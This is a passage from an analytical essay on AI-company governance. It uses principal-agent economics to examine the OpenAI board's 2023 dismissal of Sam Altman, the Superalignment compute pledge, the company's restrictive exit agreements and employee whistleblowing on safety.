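A small example, with invented numbers, shows why the weakest minimum in Falk and Kosfeld's game did the most harm. Suppose that four agents out of ten give nothing when free and the other six give 40 each, so the average is 24. The principal then imposes a minimum of m. The four selfish agents now give m, a gain of 4m. Three of the generous agents take offence and also drop to m, a loss of 3 × (40 − m). The other three keep giving 40. Control pays if

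4m > 3 × (40 − m)

which means that m has to be more than about 17. A minimum of 5 reduces the average from 24 to 15.5, a minimum of 10 reduces it to 19, and a minimum of 20 raises it to 26. This is roughly the pattern that Falk and Kosfeld found. If only one of the six generous agents takes offence, any minimum above 8 pays. If nobody is generous to begin with, every minimum pays.

The practical lesson is to use a control only if it compels most of what the company needs. Suppose a developer worries that staff will copy a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned. It can design its systems so that no one person can move the weights out, which works even if it annoys people. Asking everyone to certify each month that they have copied nothing conveys similar suspicion but stops only those who would be uncomfortable lying on a form.

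The example assumes that the principal cares about the average transfer, but in security one bad case can outweigh everything else. With a minimum of 10, the average transfer falls but the smallest rises from 0 to 10. A company for which a single theft would be a disaster might reasonably accept a lot of resentment to rule it out.

For controls that discourage candour, however, the experiments probably understate the harm. In the laboratory, control and resentment affect the same number, so a high enough minimum makes up for the lost goodwill. In a company, a control can limit one thing while the resentment it causes reduces another. Strict limits on whom researchers may talk to could stop leaks of trade secrets but also make those researchers less willing to volunteer doubts about a safety test. No one can set a minimum for doubts volunteered, because only the researcher knows which ones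 she has kept to herself. As in the multitask model, the control puts at risk the effort that the company can't measure.

### Reasons and equal treatment

How a company introduces a control can change what people infer from it. Schnedler and Vadovic tested whether agents resent control less when they consider it legitimate. They predicted less resentment when the control was not aimed at one particular agent, or when it protected something the principal already owned, and their results supported both predictions. *Hidden Costs of Control Under Aligned Monetary Incentives* adds an investor to the game as a third player and lets the principal limit how far the agent can return the investor's generosity. Hidden costs appeared even though the principal and agent had no financial conflict, but they were smaller when the principal used an impersonal rule. These findings, together with Kessler and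 Leider's results on restrictions that bind both sides, are fairly good evidence for applying controls equally.

When a company searches particular researchers' phones, as OpenAI reportedly did in 2026, those researchers learn that the company suspects them. A rule requiring every employee, including the chief executive, to handle model weights on a monitored device does not single anyone out as a suspect.

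Equal treatment doesn't remove every problem. If Sliwka is right, a rule for everyone may still suggest that misconduct is common, and people who follow the crowd may then misbehave too. The reason given for the rule therefore matters. Telling staff that the rule exists because colleagues have been leaking makes leaking sound normal, while telling them that it exists because foreign intelligence services try to steal models places the threat outside the company and gives them a purpose they may share. The explanation has to be true, and staff need to be able to see that the rule fits it. If they are told that a measure is about foreign spies, they will notice if managers use it mainly to find out who has been talking to journalists.

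Consent may do more than explanation to make control work. In Kessler and Leider's experiment, control worked when both players had chosen it, which suggests letting safety researchers help write the rules they will work under. But employees agree less freely than participants in a laboratory, since they may sign a monitoring policy only because the alternative is to resign.

### From students to researchers and executives

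The experiments are useful for understanding how control affects people's behavior, but not for estimating how large the effects would be at an AI developer. In Kessler and Leider's game, the agent's 120 points were worth $6 in a round. Falk and Kosfeld found the same pattern when principals could first offer the agent payment, but the sums were still small and the relationship ended within minutes. A senior AI researcher may earn hundreds of thousands of dollars a year and work with the same manager for several years. That longer relationship gives her more reason to hide her irritation at being controlled, but also more time to act on it.

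She can also leave, which the students could not. If monitoring drives away the people who dislike it most, those who remain will look untroubled, and a company that measures only the performance of current staff will miss the harm. A safety team could lose its most independent members this way. On the other hand, people who join a company knowing that it has strict security have chosen to work under it, as staff at banks and nuclear plants do. None of the laboratory studies lets agents choose which principal to work for, so they can't show which of these effects is larger.

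Laboratory experiments with anonymous pairs also don't measure how colleagues influence each other's reactions to a control. Staff at a company discuss a new control with each other and compare it with how the company behaved before. One heavy-handed search could damage the trust of hundreds of people who were never searched, and a good explanation from a respected manager could also spread.

Executives are a different case again because their jobs come with audits, disclosure rules and a board whose duty is to check on them. An ordinary request for documents should not surprise or offend a chief executive. A hidden failure also does much more harm at that level, which favours strict control even if it causes some resentment. The experiments do suggest that boards should request such documents routinely, because a request made only once directors have begun to doubt the chief executive reveals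 that doubt.

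## OpenAI's board and its chief executive, 2023

By the autumn of 2023, several of OpenAI's directors had begun to doubt Sam Altman, the chief executive. They hid their doubts from him until the day they dismissed him, which they had a clear legal right to do. Five days later he was back, and three of the four directors who had voted against him were leaving the board.

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and later added a for-profit arm to raise money. The nonprofit's board controlled both, an arrangement meant to keep investors from taking over. Microsoft, the largest investor, had committed more than $13 billion. After several departures, the board had six members: chief executive Sam Altman, president Greg Brockman, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. The bylaws let a majority remove any director without warning.

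### Five days in November

On Friday 17 November, the other four directors removed Altman as chief executive and removed both him and Brockman from the board. OpenAI (2023) announced that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, would be interim chief executive. The board said Altman had not been consistently candid with it, but gave no examples. Brockman resigned from the company within hours, and some senior researchers followed him.

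Over the weekend the directors discussed Altman's return with him. They also talked to Anthropic about a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership, as Sutskever later confirmed in testimony covered by CNA's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof*. The merger talks ended quickly. On Sunday the board replaced Murati, who wanted Altman back, with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch.

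On Monday 20 November, 745 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Sutskever also signed. Microsoft had offered to hire Altman, Brockman and their colleagues, so the staff had jobs to go to. On 21 November the board agreed to rehire Altman.

The staff also had money at stake. The investment firm Thrive Capital was preparing to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt, but it went ahead after he returned. An employee might have signed the letter out of loyalty, to protect the sale, or because nearly everyone else was signing. Toner later said that many employees feared retaliation if they did not support Altman. The threat the staff made in the letter is therefore weak evidence of what they thought of him.

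### The directors' case against Altman

In a joint statement in March 2024, Toner and McCauley wrote that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable" (quoted in Techlife News, *OPENAI HAS FULL CONFIDENCE IN CEO SAM ALTMAN*, 2024). Two months later Toner gave examples, saying that Altman had withheld information about the release of ChatGPT and his ownership of OpenAI's start-up fund, and had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.

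More evidence emerged in 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial in Oakland, California. Musk, a co-founder who now runs a competing AI business, accused the company of abandoning its charitable purpose. Fortune (2026) reported that Toner testified by video that there had been "no one single cause" for the dismissal, but a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's candour and his resistance to oversight. Shivon Zilis, a former director, said the board had "voiced extreme concern" that the company was releasing ChatGPT without informing it, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Zilis works for another of Musk's companies and has four children with him, so she was not a neutral witness.

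The most detailed document is a 52-page memo that Sutskever wrote for the three outside directors in 2023. He opened it by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against each other. Sutskever said in a deposition in October 2025 that the outside directors had asked him for supporting screenshots. He sent the memo as a disappearing email because he feared it would leak, and he kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to end the discussions.

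The deposition also showed that little in the memo had been checked. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. The memo repeated her account of why Altman had left an earlier job, which was based on what another executive had told her. Sutskever never asked that executive about it, and he hadn't spoken to several other people named in the memo. He said that it "didn't occur" to him and that he had since learned the importance of first-hand knowledge.

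Murati later testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the company's internal safety board. This was incorrect, and when a lawyer asked whether she thought Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "no" (Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*). The memo has a section on what appears to be the same episode.

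When Musk's lawyer put the directors' accusations to Altman in court, Altman mostly asked to see the specific testimony or said he wasn't aware of it, and he did not rebut the accusations in detail, according to Gold and Delouya (2026) in *There was a 'morale boost' when Elon Musk left OpenAI*.

Several people who worked closely with Altman have said under oath that he misled them or told colleagues contradictory things. Murati and Sutskever now run companies that compete with OpenAI, which is a reason to treat their testimony with caution, although Sutskever also holds OpenAI shares worth about $7 billion and had nothing obvious to gain by damaging its chief executive. The jury rejected Musk's suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The suit was about OpenAI's shift towards profit, so the verdict doesn't settle whether Altman deceived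 the board.

### The WilmerHale review

Altman agreed to an investigation as part of the deal that brought him back. In December 2023 a special committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024.

WilmerHale concluded that a breakdown of trust between the board and Altman led to his dismissal. It found that the directors had not acted out of concern about product safety or security, the pace of development, or the company's finances. It also found that they had acted on a shortened timetable, without warning important partners, conducting a full inquiry or letting Altman respond. The board had been within its rights to dismiss him, the review concluded, but his conduct "did not mandate removal". According to Daily Journal, Bret Taylor, the new chair,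 told reporters the review had also found that the old board acted in good faith.

Both sides could cite these findings. WilmerHale concluded that the board's public statement accurately gave its reasons, which means the directors did believe Altman had not been candid. The published summary includes no finding on whether they were right. WilmerHale also found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", but a board may dismiss a chief executive it is not obliged to dismiss, so removal was not necessarily a mistake. OpenAI released no full report, so outsiders cannot check how WilmerHale weighed the evidence.

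The finding about product safety means only that the directors did not dismiss Altman over a belief that a particular model was dangerous. But if he misstated whether a model needed a safety review, as Murati testified, they had reason to distrust what he would tell them about a dangerous model later.

### Formal and real authority

A board can have every legal power and still decide very little. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions.

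In their model, a principal and an agent can carry out one of several projects or none. The projects look alike until someone investigates, and at least one is so bad that choosing blindly is worse than doing nothing. The principal learns what each project is worth with probability E, and the agent with probability e. If she is informed, she picks her own favourite. If only he is informed, he proposes his favourite and she approves it, because she expects to do worse by choosing for herself or refusing. If neither is informed, nothing happens. The agent therefore decides with probability

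(1 − E) × e

Suppose a part-time board is informed about 20% of decisions and the chief executive about 80%. He decides when he is informed and the board is not, which has probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The board decides with probability 0.2, and nobody decides in the remaining 0.16. He controls about three-quarters of the decisions that anyone makes, although the board could overrule him on all of them.

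How much this matters depends on how closely the principal's and agent's interests align. Aghion and Tirole use α (alpha) for the share of the principal's best possible payoff that she can expect when the agent gets his way. The table sets her best payoff at 1 and leaves out the cost of her own investigations.

| Case | E | e | Chief executive decides | Value to the board, α = 0.5 | Value to the board, α = 0.9 |
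|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part-time board | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.78 |
| Better-informed board | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Better-informed board, less initiative | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.73 |

The last row accounts for a drawback of oversight. An agent who expects his principal to overrule him has less reason to look for good projects, so e falls. A board can lose more from this than it gains by being informed if its interests are close to the agent's, but it should investigate anyway if they are far apart. A principal who trusts her agent also has less reason to investigate him, which makes misplaced trust hard to discover.

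Aghion and Tirole also ask when an agent will volunteer information that helps the principal investigate. If she becomes informed, she chooses, and he gets a share β (beta) of his best payoff. If she doesn't, he gets his way with probability e. So he helps her only if β is greater than e. With e at 0.8, a chief executive who cared only about these payoffs would withhold such information from the board unless he expected its choices to give him more than 80% of what he wanted. He could do this without being unusually dishonest. His incentive to withhold information grows as he becomes better informed, which is also when the board most needs his help.

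OpenAI's outside directors were in roughly this position. Sutskever recalled seeing McCauley at the office about as often as the board met, and he believed Toner lived in Washington at least part of the time. If Zilis and Toner are right about ChatGPT, the board did not get to approve the company's most important launch. The directors learned enough to act against Altman only when two of his executives bypassed him.

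### Why the right to dismiss was not enough

Once the directors believed they were informed, they used their formal authority, as Aghion and Tirole's model predicts. But they lost because the staff could leave. The basic model leaves out quitting because none of the principal's choices makes the agent worse off than doing nothing. Aghion and Tirole note that quitting becomes important once the principal's preferred choice could leave the agent much worse off.

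Another version of their model is closer to the board's situation. The principal lets the agent act freely and can reverse his decision later, but reversing it does some harm. She therefore steps in only when the benefit outweighs the harm. For OpenAI's board, the harm depended on how many people would leave.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the directors valued OpenAI at 60 under Altman and at 100 under someone they trusted, but at only 5 if nearly all the staff left. If p is the probability that they leave, dismissing him is worthwhile when

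100 × (1 − p) + 5 × p > 60

which means that p has to be below about 42%. Sutskever said he had not expected the employees to feel strongly either way, so he presumably thought p was small. The letter, together with Microsoft's offer, pushed it far above 42%. The staff's threat did not have to be certain to work. A board that thought there was an even chance they were bluffing should still have given way.

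The directors could have refused to reinstate Altman and let the company collapse. According to Sutskever, when executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, Toner replied that this could be consistent with its mission. A nonprofit whose purpose is safe AI could take that position in principle. But Microsoft's offer weakened it, because Altman and most of the staff would probably have continued the same work at a company the nonprofit did not control. Sutskever rejected the idea at the time. He testified that he supported Altman's return because otherwise "the company would be destroyed", as quoted in Observer's *Ilya Sutskever Sheds New Light on OpenAI’s Power Struggle in Musk-Altman Case* (2026).

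The board had formal authority over OpenAI's legal entities, and through them over its computers and code. But it could not force the people who knew how to use them to keep working there, so its control over the company was much weaker without their consent.

### Whether better preparation would have saved the board

Another explanation is that the board's design was adequate and its members used it badly. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that the phrase about candour "just didn't sort of suffice" and that the directors could have told him what had happened, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI board drama, ‘amateur city’*. Murati also pressed the directors for a fuller justification. Sutskever called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. WilmerHale's findings about the missing inquiry and lack of notice also support this explanation.

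A better-prepared board could have hired its own investigators, interviewed the people named in the memo and written down specific findings. Before announcing the decision, it could have secured an interim chief executive who supported it. Instead, OpenAI's board chose Murati, who had supplied much of the evidence but wanted Altman to stay. These mistakes probably made the revolt larger.

Murati's position is the best reason to doubt that a fuller explanation would have been enough. She knew more of the evidence than almost anyone, and some of it came from her own experience. She still wanted Altman to remain because she thought OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart" without him, Khaleej Times reported. Employees with shares to sell could have believed every accusation and still wanted him to stay.

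The board was also poorly prepared partly because it depended on management. To run a proper inquiry, the directors would have had to interview people who reported to Altman, and one of them would probably have told him. Sutskever expected Altman to shut the discussions down if he heard of them. Secrecy protected the directors from that, but it prevented them from testing the evidence or preparing Microsoft. Routine access to documents and staff would have made secrecy less necessary.

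Preparation and design therefore both mattered. If the board had documented its case and found a willing successor, it might have kept enough staff to survive, but it would still have faced the share sale and an investor ready to hire everyone. Nobody can say how the employees would have responded if the dismissal had been well run.

### The board since then

In March 2024, along with the review, OpenAI announced three new directors: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Nicole Seligman and Fidji Simo. Altman also returned to the board. The company adopted new governance guidelines, tightened its conflict-of-interest policy and set up an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors. A hotline can raise E if staff trust it.

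In May 2024 the board created a Safety and Security Committee, which at first included Altman. He left it that September, so he no longer helped oversee his own safety decisions. The committee belongs to the nonprofit's board. The company's for-profit arm is now OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, which is a business with a stated public purpose alongside profit.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, joined the nonprofit board and the committee in September 2026. He also attends the commercial company's board meetings as a nonvoting observer, according to Raj in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*. This gives the committee an expert who can question technical claims and hear business discussions directly. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI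 industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He asked the world to judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

These changes mostly address what the board knows and do less about the staff's power to leave. OpenAI now has about 4,500 employees, too many for one rival to hire over a weekend, as Microsoft offered to do in 2023. But investors have valued the company at $852 billion, about ten times its valuation in the 2023 share sale. Employees and investors other than Microsoft own more than half of it. If the board dismissed a popular chief executive today, far more money would depend on reversing the decision.

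## OpenAI's safety team and its exit agreements, 2023 to 2024

Ilya Sutskever, who voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023, co-led a safety team called Superalignment. In the summer of 2023, OpenAI had promised a large amount of computing power for the team's field of research. Within six months of Altman's return, Sutskever had resigned, OpenAI had dissolved the team, and people who knew the team's work said OpenAI had never delivered the computing power. They spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or the OpenAI shares they had already earned.

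### The promise of 20%

OpenAI announced the team on 5 July 2023. The team worked on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend, and focused on future systems much smarter than any human. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) stated that the company had no way of preventing such a system from "going rogue" and set a goal of solving the main technical problems within four years. The company planned to build an automated researcher about as capable as a human and run it on a vast scale, so the work depended heavily on chips.

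The company pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Jan Leike, the team's other leader, tweeted that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). But the pledge did not make clear how much compute was due by when. According to a source in Kahn's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024), the team never learned which of several schedules OpenAI had in mind. The table gives each schedule as a share of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023.

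| Possible schedule | Each of the first three years | Fourth year |
|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20% | 20% |
| 20% in total, spread evenly | 5% | 5% |
| 20% in total, mostly at the end | 1–2% | 14–17% |

The team lasted about ten months. Under either schedule that totals 20%, OpenAI could have given it very little compute in that time without yet breaking its promise.

The phrase "secured to date" also limited the promise more than many people noticed. If, hypothetically, OpenAI's computing power doubled every year, a fifth of what it had in July 2023 would be only 2.5% of what it had three years later. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, wrote in its newsletter that the team was "armed with 20% of OpenAI's compute", without mentioning that the pledge covered only compute secured by July 2023 and was spread over four years.

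It was also unclear who would get the computing power. OpenAI opened its announcement by saying that it was starting a new team and dedicating the 20% "to this effort". Further down, it called the team its "chief basic research bet" and said it expected many other teams to contribute. In an August 2024 post that NDTV reproduced, Altman said the commitment was to "safety efforts across the entire company" and that OpenAI had announced this the year before. The passage about other teams partly supports him. But the pledge was for superintelligence alignment, and OpenAI had said that the new team's work was in addition to its existing work on the safety of products like ChatGPT. Counting that existing work towards the 20% would go well beyond the original wording.

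### What the team got

Six people familiar with the team told Kahn that OpenAI never gave it anything close to 20%. The team received a much smaller share through the company's ordinary budget, which managers reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra chips between budget meetings, but senior managers routinely turned them down. The sources said Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals and Murati was among those who made the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

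Five of the sources said the shortage got worse after the fight over Altman's dismissal. Sutskever, the only person on the team with enough influence to win arguments over chips, never came back to work. Another source said the problem had existed from the beginning, in which case the refusals did not start as a punishment for Sutskever's vote.

Leike resigned in the same week as Sutskever in May 2024 and gave his reasons publicly. He wrote that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities, until they reached a "breaking point" (BTW Media). He also wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". His account supports what the anonymous sources said about the shortage of chips, though "sometimes" is milder than what they described. Leike also thought the culture could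 be repaired, and told OpenAI's employees that they could "ship" the change it needed (Goldman, 2024).

Altman and Brockman thanked Leike and agreed that safety work had to keep up with each new model. They said they would put more emphasis on testing models under development than on theories about how to make future ones safe. That may justify giving chips to other teams, but it doesn't answer the charge that OpenAI had broken a promise to Leike's team.

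OpenAI told the team's roughly 25 remaining members that it was dissolving the team and moving them to other work. By August, another eight safety researchers had left the company, including co-founder John Schulman, according to Fortune (2024).

### Why nobody could enforce the promise

OpenAI made its pledge to the public, which had no contract with the company. The team's members had employment contracts, but their managers set their budget. The nonprofit's board could in theory have ordered the company to hand over the chips, but most of the directors who had challenged Altman were gone by the time the shortage became acute.

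As with any relational contract, OpenAI could therefore be expected to keep the promise only if it valued the team's future cooperation more than the other uses it had for the chips. The team had little leverage. If all 25 members of Superalignment had threatened to leave, as nearly the whole staff had done in November, product development could have continued much as before.

Managers who refused requests for chips were not necessarily being reckless. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who had worked with OpenAI's safety staff, found the people he met there "dead serious" about getting AI right. In *Openness on OpenAI*, he also asked what fraction of a company's computing power should go to alignment research, and said he didn't know. The managers might have honestly believed that other work, including other safety work, would make better use of the chips. But a company pledges a specific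 amount so that researchers don't have to justify their requests again every quarter.

In July 2024 five senators, led by Brian Schatz of Hawaii, asked OpenAI whether it would honour the pledge. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024) reported that Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, replied that the company would continue to honour it "over multiple years". The original four years end in July 2027. To check whether OpenAI kept the pledge, an outsider would need to know how much computing power it had secured by July 2023, which the announcement didn't disclose, and how much has since gone to alignment research.

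### How the exit agreements worked

Former members of the team could have told the public what they had received, but OpenAI's exit agreements made this expensive. The journalist Kelsey Piper revealed the agreements' terms in Vox on 17 May 2024, the day Leike published his reasons for resigning. *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, 2024) described a four-step arrangement that depended on employees' equity, their financial stake in the company.

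1. OpenAI paid employees partly in units of equity. The units vested over time, meaning that an employee earned the right to keep them by staying long enough.
2. When she left, she got a letter saying she was "required to sign a release of claims agreement within 60 days" to keep her vested units. Hasnain quotes this passage from Vox's later reporting. A release of claims is a promise not to sue, and many employers ask for one.
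3. The agreement she received contained much more than a release. It included a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company, which lasted for the rest of her life. She also could not tell anyone that the agreement existed.
4. If she refused to sign, or signed and later broke the terms, she could lose all her vested equity, which might be worth millions of dollars.

Companies often offer departing staff extra money in exchange for silence, but departing OpenAI employees could lose pay they had already earned if they refused. In two cases that Vox reviewed, they had only seven days to decide before the documents expired.

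A court might have refused to enforce some of this, because a contract normally requires each side to give something, and the employee had already earned her equity. But she would have had to risk the equity, and probably pay for a lawsuit, to find out.

Suppose her units are worth $2 million and she thinks there is a 5% chance that OpenAI would take them if she criticised it. Her expected loss from speaking is

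0.05 × $2,000,000 = $100,000

A former employee will keep quiet unless speaking is worth more to her than the risk to her equity, even if she thinks the company would almost certainly do nothing. Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and no case has come to light in which it did. The clause could still have done harm, because a company never has to carry out a threat that everyone obeys. The secrecy also stopped former employees from learning from each other's experiences. If one of them had criticised OpenAI and kept her units, the others might never have heard, and so would have had no reason to lower their estimate of the risk.

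### Kokotajlo's refusal and the leaked documents

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 and left in April 2024 without signing the exit agreement, which put his vested equity at risk. This left him free to tell Vox that he had resigned because he "gradually lost trust in OpenAI leadership and their ability to responsibly handle AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is OpenAI's term for the human-level AI it is trying to build.

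The day after Piper's article appeared, Altman wrote that he was "genuinely embarrassed" by the provision. He said he "did not know this was happening" and should have. He added that OpenAI was already changing its exit documents and that former employees worried about an agreement they had signed could contact him.

Four days later, Vox published some of the documents. Quartz reported that they seemed to contradict Altman, because he and other senior executives had signed papers that put former employees' equity at risk. Altman's signature was dated 10 April 2023. Kwon and the vice president in charge of personnel had signed a separation letter that stated the 60-day requirement in plain language. In a leaked message to staff, Kwon said that the provision dated from 2019 and that "the team" had noticed it about a month earlier. He took the blame for how long it had lasted.

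Altman formally approved the documents giving OpenAI this power when he signed them. He may not have read the relevant passages or known how staff were using them, because chief executives sign many papers that lawyers prepare. If his denial is true, he approved a threat to his own employees' savings without noticing it. Kwon's position is harder to explain as an oversight, because the letter he signed stated the requirement directly to the departing employee.

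OpenAI then withdrew the terms. A spokesperson told Senator Chuck Grassley that the company had voided the non-disparagement provisions for all current and former employees in May and had since updated its documents, according to Press Herald (2024). Altman said the company had also voided the provisions that could cancel vested equity. In his letter to the senators, Kwon made an exception for mutual agreements, in which OpenAI also promises not to criticise the employee.

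Former employees had filed a complaint with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, alleging that OpenAI's agreements illegally discouraged staff from reporting concerns to the federal government. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected reports to any government agency. The senators had also asked about the occasional events at which employees can sell their shares. Shares in a private company are hard to sell outside these events, so a company could hurt a critic financially by excluding them from a sale, even without touching their equity. OpenAI answered that it had never cancelled vested equity and never would, which left open who could sell.

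### How much silence the clause explains

Many people had wondered why OpenAI's former employees said so little, and Piper argued that the exit agreements were the reason. Platformer's *OpenAI loses its voice* raised the same possibility about Sutskever, who on leaving said only that his next project was personally meaningful to him. The agreements are documented, but their effect on any particular person's willingness to speak is an inference.

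In a hypothetical group of 100 people who leave, ten have serious concerns about safety and five of those would speak publicly if they were free to, but because of the clause only one does. The clause has then suppressed 80% of the criticism the public would have heard. Yet of the 99 people who are silent, only four are silent because of the clause. The other 95 have no serious concerns or would rather not speak publicly. The clause would be very harmful in this case, but an observer still could not assume that it explained a given person's silence.

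Sutskever's case illustrates the difficulty. OpenAI withdrew the terms in the month he left, but he did not describe Altman's conduct in detail until October 2025, when lawyers questioned him under oath. The clause may have contributed to his silence at first, but he must have had other reasons.

The best evidence that people were afraid is that Kahn's sources told him they feared for their jobs or their equity, even in the week when OpenAI's critics had the most public support.

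### The dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner

Dismissal was a more immediate worry for current employees than their exit papers. In April 2024, after an internal investigation, OpenAI fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information, according to Silicon UK's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner, an ally of Sutskever, was a member of the Superalignment team, and Izmailov had also spent time on it. The first reports didn't specify what they had allegedly leaked.

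In a June interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Aschenbrenner said that the alleged leak was a planning document about safety and security, which he had sent to three outside researchers for comments after removing what he considered sensitive. He had earlier shared with some directors a memo criticising OpenAI's protection against theft by foreign spies, and he said the company told him the memo was a major reason for his dismissal. OpenAI denied that the concerns he raised, including with the board, led to his dismissal.

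Aschenbrenner says he sent a document outside the company. The dispute is over whether it was confidential and whether it was the real reason he was fired. The public can't settle either question without the document and the investigators' findings. His former colleagues couldn't be sure either, and an employee thinking of writing a critical memo to the board had to consider that he might be telling the truth.

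### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI developers published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that AI companies know a great deal about the risks of their systems but have financial reasons to avoid oversight and little obligation to share what they know. Employees are among the few people who could inform the public, they said, but confidentiality agreements prevent them. Ordinary whistleblower protections covered illegal conduct, but many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet regulated. Later laws have partly filled this gap.

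They asked AI companies to accept four principles.

- A company would not prohibit criticism about risks, or punish it by interfering with vested equity.
- It would provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise such concerns with its board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
- It would support open criticism, letting staff raise concerns with the public as well, as long as they protected trade secrets.
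- It would not retaliate against people who made confidential information about risks public after other channels had failed. The signatories accepted that staff should try an adequate anonymous channel first, once one existed.

Eleven of the letter's thirteen signatories were current or former OpenAI employees. Five former employees, including Kokotajlo, gave their names, while two others and the four current employees who signed stayed anonymous. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of any company to sign openly. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, three of the best-known AI researchers, endorsed the letter.

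Some of the signatories wrote that they feared retaliation, which is consistent with who signed by name and who didn't. Withdrawing the exit terms doesn't seem to have removed the fear, since two former employees withheld their names after OpenAI had said it would not enforce the terms. They may have distrusted the announcement, or had other reasons, such as a new employer who disliked publicity.

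The Decoder reported that OpenAI pointed to its anonymous hotline and its new Safety and Security Committee. By then it had dropped most of its non-disparagement terms, which largely met the letter's first request. The hotline partly met the second, but Altman was then a member of the committee, so an employee with a concern about him would have had good reason to want the independent organisation the letter asked for.

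The last request was the hardest for any company to accept. The signatories didn't define an adequate channel or say who would decide that it had failed. A company could reasonably fear that an employee who had lost an argument would declare the process a failure and publish the company's secrets. But if the company alone decides, it can rule that the process is adequate, which leaves the employee with no other way to raise the concern.

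Kokotajlo told the New York Times that OpenAI was "recklessly racing" to be first to build AGI, a quotation that Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* repeats, but the letter itself describes no particular incident or dangerous decision, which also weakened it as a warning. The signatories could hardly describe one while they were bound to keep OpenAI's secrets, so readers had to trust that there was something specific to warn about.

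### Reorganisations since 2024

In September 2024, four months after OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team, Altman announced that Joshua Achiam would lead a new Mission Alignment team. By February 2026 OpenAI had disbanded that team too and moved its seven members to other work, Platformer reported in *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Achiam became the company's chief futurist.

Whether the mission alignment team was a safety team depends on which description one accepts. Ropek (2026), in *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, quoted OpenAI's statement that the team worked on keeping AI systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values". Another version of the article, which Ftrain quotes, says the team existed to communicate the company's mission to employees and the public. Data Phoenix adds that it was supposed to check that OpenAI's internal operations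 were consistent with the mission. If these accounts are right, the team mostly did not look for risks in AI models, and its disbanding is weaker evidence about technical safety work than the disbanding of Superalignment was.

A larger change came in July 2026, when Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, announced that he was leaving and OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, the new vice president of research and safety. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said safety work should be "integrated with frontier-model development" and have an earlier, more direct part in decisions about models and launches.

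Superalignment's history partly supports this argument. A separate team with a famous leader and a public pledge still couldn't get the chips it asked for, and researchers who help to build a model may learn about its problems sooner. But one executive now has to weigh research progress against safety before anyone above her hears of a conflict. The company's spending on safety also becomes harder to measure. When the same engineers make a model more useful and more obedient, OpenAI could count their chips as safety research, product development or both, which makes Altman's version of the 20% pledge almost impossible to check.

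More people left over the summer. *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (Axios, 2026) reports that Achiam and the head of ethics had both gone by mid-August, as had Sandhini Agarwal, a former leader of safety teams. One of Axios' sources described the wider executive departures, which included sales and operations, as an overdue removal of underperforming leaders. None of the three is known to have resigned in protest, so their exits are weaker evidence about OpenAI's priorities than the exit of Leike, who gave his reasons.

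In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. The team assessed whether models could cause catastrophes. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI disputes the report and says the team still exists. The company still had a head of preparedness in July, which fits its account but doesn't show how many people were left to do the work.

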